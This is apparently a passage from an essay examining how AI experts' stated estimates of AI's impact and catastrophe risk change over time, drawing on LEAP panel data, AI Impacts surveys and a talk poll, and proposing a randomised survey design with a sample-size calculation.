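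The ten "experts" were self-described, however, and only two of them changed their answers. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median answer was already 40% to 60% before it started. After listening to Soares, some may have felt they ought to give a higher number, although the anonymous poll should have reduced that pressure. Others may have ticked the same range because they remembered ticking it an hour earlier. Soares also co-wrote the study of his talk.

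The poll offered only seven ranges, which could hide real changes. Someone whose estimate rose from 21% to 39% would have ticked "20–40%" both times, although the odds they assigned had more than doubled.

Another 40 people answered only the first poll, so the share of first-poll respondents who kept their view could be anywhere from 42%, if all 40 changed their minds, to 73%, if none did.

The audience also said how sure they were. Confidence rose for 35% of the matched group, and Kestin and Soares report that it rose even among people who didn't change their estimate. As with the urn in the earlier example, an estimate can stay the same while becoming harder to shift, so someone can give the same number first as a hesitant guess and later as a firm view.

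### The same people nine months apart

Debate, whether it lasts an hour or four months, is a poor substitute for watching AI improve. The best evidence on how watching AI improve affects people's beliefs comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

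LEAP asked its panelists in the summer of 2025, and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, how large an impact AI would have on society by 2040. They answered using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which a Level 7 technology is the most important of its decade, like credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

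Each panelist spread their probability across the levels. Someone who thought Levels 7 and 8 equally likely, for example, had an expected level of 7.5. The averages rose in every group, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
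| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The institute compared the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question at both dates. Researchers call such a group a matched panel, and it lets them measure how each person's forecast changed. The institute found that 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

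About a quarter of the panel changed their forecasts a lot in nine months, but the averages barely show it because many of the changes cancelled out. Some of this movement may be noise, like the day-to-day variation Christiano described in his own number. If random changes are as likely to go up as down, and nobody truly lowered their forecast, noise would explain the 11% whose forecasts fell and another 11% whose forecasts rose. Only the remaining 4% of the panel would then have made a large real change.

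The 74% figure may also overstate stability, because one level is a big step, like the one from credit cards to electricity. Among the matched experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of them switched to it from another level. Many of these people could still have counted as staying within one level.

The probability of an extreme outcome can change even more with little effect on the expected level. Suppose someone in 2025 gave Level 10 a probability of 10% and Level 8 the other 90%, for an expected level of 8.2. If they then raised Level 10 to 40% and lowered Level 8 to 60%, their expected level would rise by only 0.6, to 8.8, but their odds of the most extreme outcome would be six times as high.

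Superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did, and they seem to have had more to correct. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The superforecasters' larger increase therefore looks like a response to evidence, although the public had also underestimated AI and hardly changed its estimates.

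Even so, most individual forecasts changed little, and the experts' own uncertainty helps explain why. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. Experts who are that unsure can take in a lot of news before any of it falls outside what they thought possible.

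LEAP's result gives an observer a better starting point than the 50% in the earlier examples, though still a rough one. Suppose 74% of people keep their beliefs over nine months. If the same 26% account for all later changes, 74% will still have their original beliefs after three years. If instead 26% of those who still hold their original beliefs change them in each nine-month period and never change back, only about 30% will. Under the strong pressure in the earlier example, a restatement would then leave an observer 82% confident that the belief is unchanged in the first case and 40% confident in the second.

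These results are about how much AI will matter, not how dangerous it is. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the US over the next 20 years. A panelist could decide that AI was more like agriculture than electricity and also become less worried about it.

### The catastrophe questions that LEAP has asked once

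LEAP asked about catastrophe in its next survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It defined catastrophe almost as the 2022 tournament had, as an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates without either assumption.

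| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Neither assumed | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The catastrophe questions that LEAP's panelists answered in May and June would be ideal to repeat, but LEAP doesn't seem to have done so yet. The next survey covered benefits such as longer lives and higher incomes, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes. In September the institute was still citing the earlier answers. So nobody knows how many panelists have since changed their estimate of catastrophe, and the only answers predate the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation.

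When LEAP asks again, its scenarios will make it possible to check whether experts update as their earlier answers implied. An expert who gave 5% overall and 10% for a world of rapid progress, and who later decides they are in that world, should move towards 10%. Moving all the way would slightly more than double their odds. If they still say 5%, either something else has reassured them or they aren't following their earlier reasoning. Tetlock used much the same check on political experts, who mostly failed to update as their earlier answers implied.

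The institute already puts similar questions to AI models, which have no careers to protect. On September 10, 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. But these models learned from text that presumably includes many famous people's p(doom)s, so their forecasts aren't independent of the public record. The four models will also change, because the institute picks them from the highest-scoring ones available. Replacing one could move the median even if the others' forecasts stayed the same, since the models disagree. On the 2050 question, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

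When the institute announced these forecasts, it also said that Amodei had put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. His 25% was for things going "really, really badly", so even professional forecasters can attach someone's earlier number to a different question.

### Repeated surveys of different people

Several larger surveys ask about AI risk without following the same people over time. The best known is the AI Impacts survey, which Dietterich declined to take. In the 2023 edition, 1,321 AI researchers answered the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard audience. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers.

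The same series shows that AI researchers' answers can change quickly as a group. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median forecast for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

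These changes are too large to suggest that experts just repeat themselves when asked about AI. But different people answered each time, so the medians can't show how many researchers changed their minds. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same definition can shift them by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole change between the two editions.

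Two surveys from 2026 asked different questions from the one behind the 5% estimate, so their results don't update it. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could want that whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported a 20% estimate that, within the next five years, AI would do something "catastrophic" that harms humanity or causes a million deaths. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, which is far short of extinction.

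In February 2026, attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some of that spread comes from the question, which combined two outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

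The median of 25% is the same as the concerned group's at the start of the 2023 collaboration, but this is weak evidence that worried experts have stayed as worried through three years of rapid progress. The organisers of both projects looked for people who took the danger seriously, and a group chosen that way can keep the same median while its members change their minds.

Suppose 100 people work on AI risk and all put the risk at 25%. Over three years, 30 of them lower their estimate to 1% and find other jobs, and their employers replace them with 30 people who believe 25%. A survey of the staff at the end would show no change, although 30 of the original 100 had changed their minds. Surveys of a society of AI sceptics would also show no change if members left when they started to worry.

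Comparing different groups can just as easily suggest a change that didn't happen. The median specialist in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the median LEAP expert gave 5% in 2026. The second figure is less than half the first, so readers could conclude that experts had become less worried. But LEAP's experts include economists and industry leaders as well as AI scientists and policy researchers, and there's no reason to think they would have said 12% in 2022.

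The LEAP comparison of 264 people is therefore more informative than any of these surveys, even though it is smaller than the AI Impacts survey and covers a milder question.

### A better test

None of these studies separates people who repeat a number because they still believe it from those who repeat it because they remember it. A panel like LEAP could do this by reminding only some members of their earlier answers.

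Researchers would first need to fix the outcome and the deadline, for example with LEAP's question about a catastrophe by 2050. Panelists would give their estimates privately. A year later, the researchers would show a random half of the panel their earlier estimates and ask everyone for new ones. Because the deadline stays at 2050, someone who says 5% in 2026 and still expects the same risk each year should say 4.8% in 2027, a difference too small to matter.

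If a random half of the people in a repeated survey are reminded of their earlier answers, both halves should contain about the same share of people whose beliefs have changed. If 45% of the people without a reminder give a different number and only 30% of those with one do, the reminder probably caused the difference. That alone wouldn't show whether the reminder hid real changes in belief or prevented people from reporting changes that hadn't happened, since reminders in surveys do both.

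The researchers should also ask everyone whether they have become more worried, less worried or neither. If 45% of each half say their worry has changed, but only 30% of the half reminded of their earlier number give a new one, then at least 15% of the reminded half have repeated their old number despite reporting a change. If instead only 30% of each half report a change in worry, the extra new numbers among people without a reminder probably come mostly from forgetfulness.

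Some people will find it hard to say whether their beliefs have changed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars answered when asked whether working with an opponent had shifted either side's beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and roughly 41% gave answers that the researchers could only classify as complicated. A p(doom) survey would work better with a few fixed choices and a space to explain.

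The number of people it would need follows from a standard formula. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 45% and 30%, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there's no difference. The number per group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² / (0.45 − 0.30)²

Here 0.375 is the average of the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of success. The answer is just over 162, so the study needs 163 people in each group, or 326 in total.

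The online table, with 39 entries, is far too small. Splitting it in half would give the researchers only about a 16% chance of detecting the difference, even if everyone on it replied. LEAP's 339 experts would be just enough if nearly all of them answered twice. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both impact surveys would be too few, though they would give about a 71% chance of detecting it.

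This design tests memory and consistency but not reputation. To test reputation, the researchers could tell a random half of each group that their new numbers would be published under their names. The same 326 people would be enough to measure the average effect of each change, because every comparison would still have 163 people on each side. But everyone would have to agree beforehand that their number might be published, and people who fear for their reputations are the most likely to refuse, so the study would probably underestimate that fear.

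Finally, the researchers would have to follow up with people who drop out. If 82 of 408 participants dropped out, the share whose beliefs had changed would be uncertain by 20 percentage points, even if the other 326 answered carefully. Emailing the dropouts one question, "more worried, less worried or the same?", might get replies from half of them, which would cut the uncertainty to 10 points.
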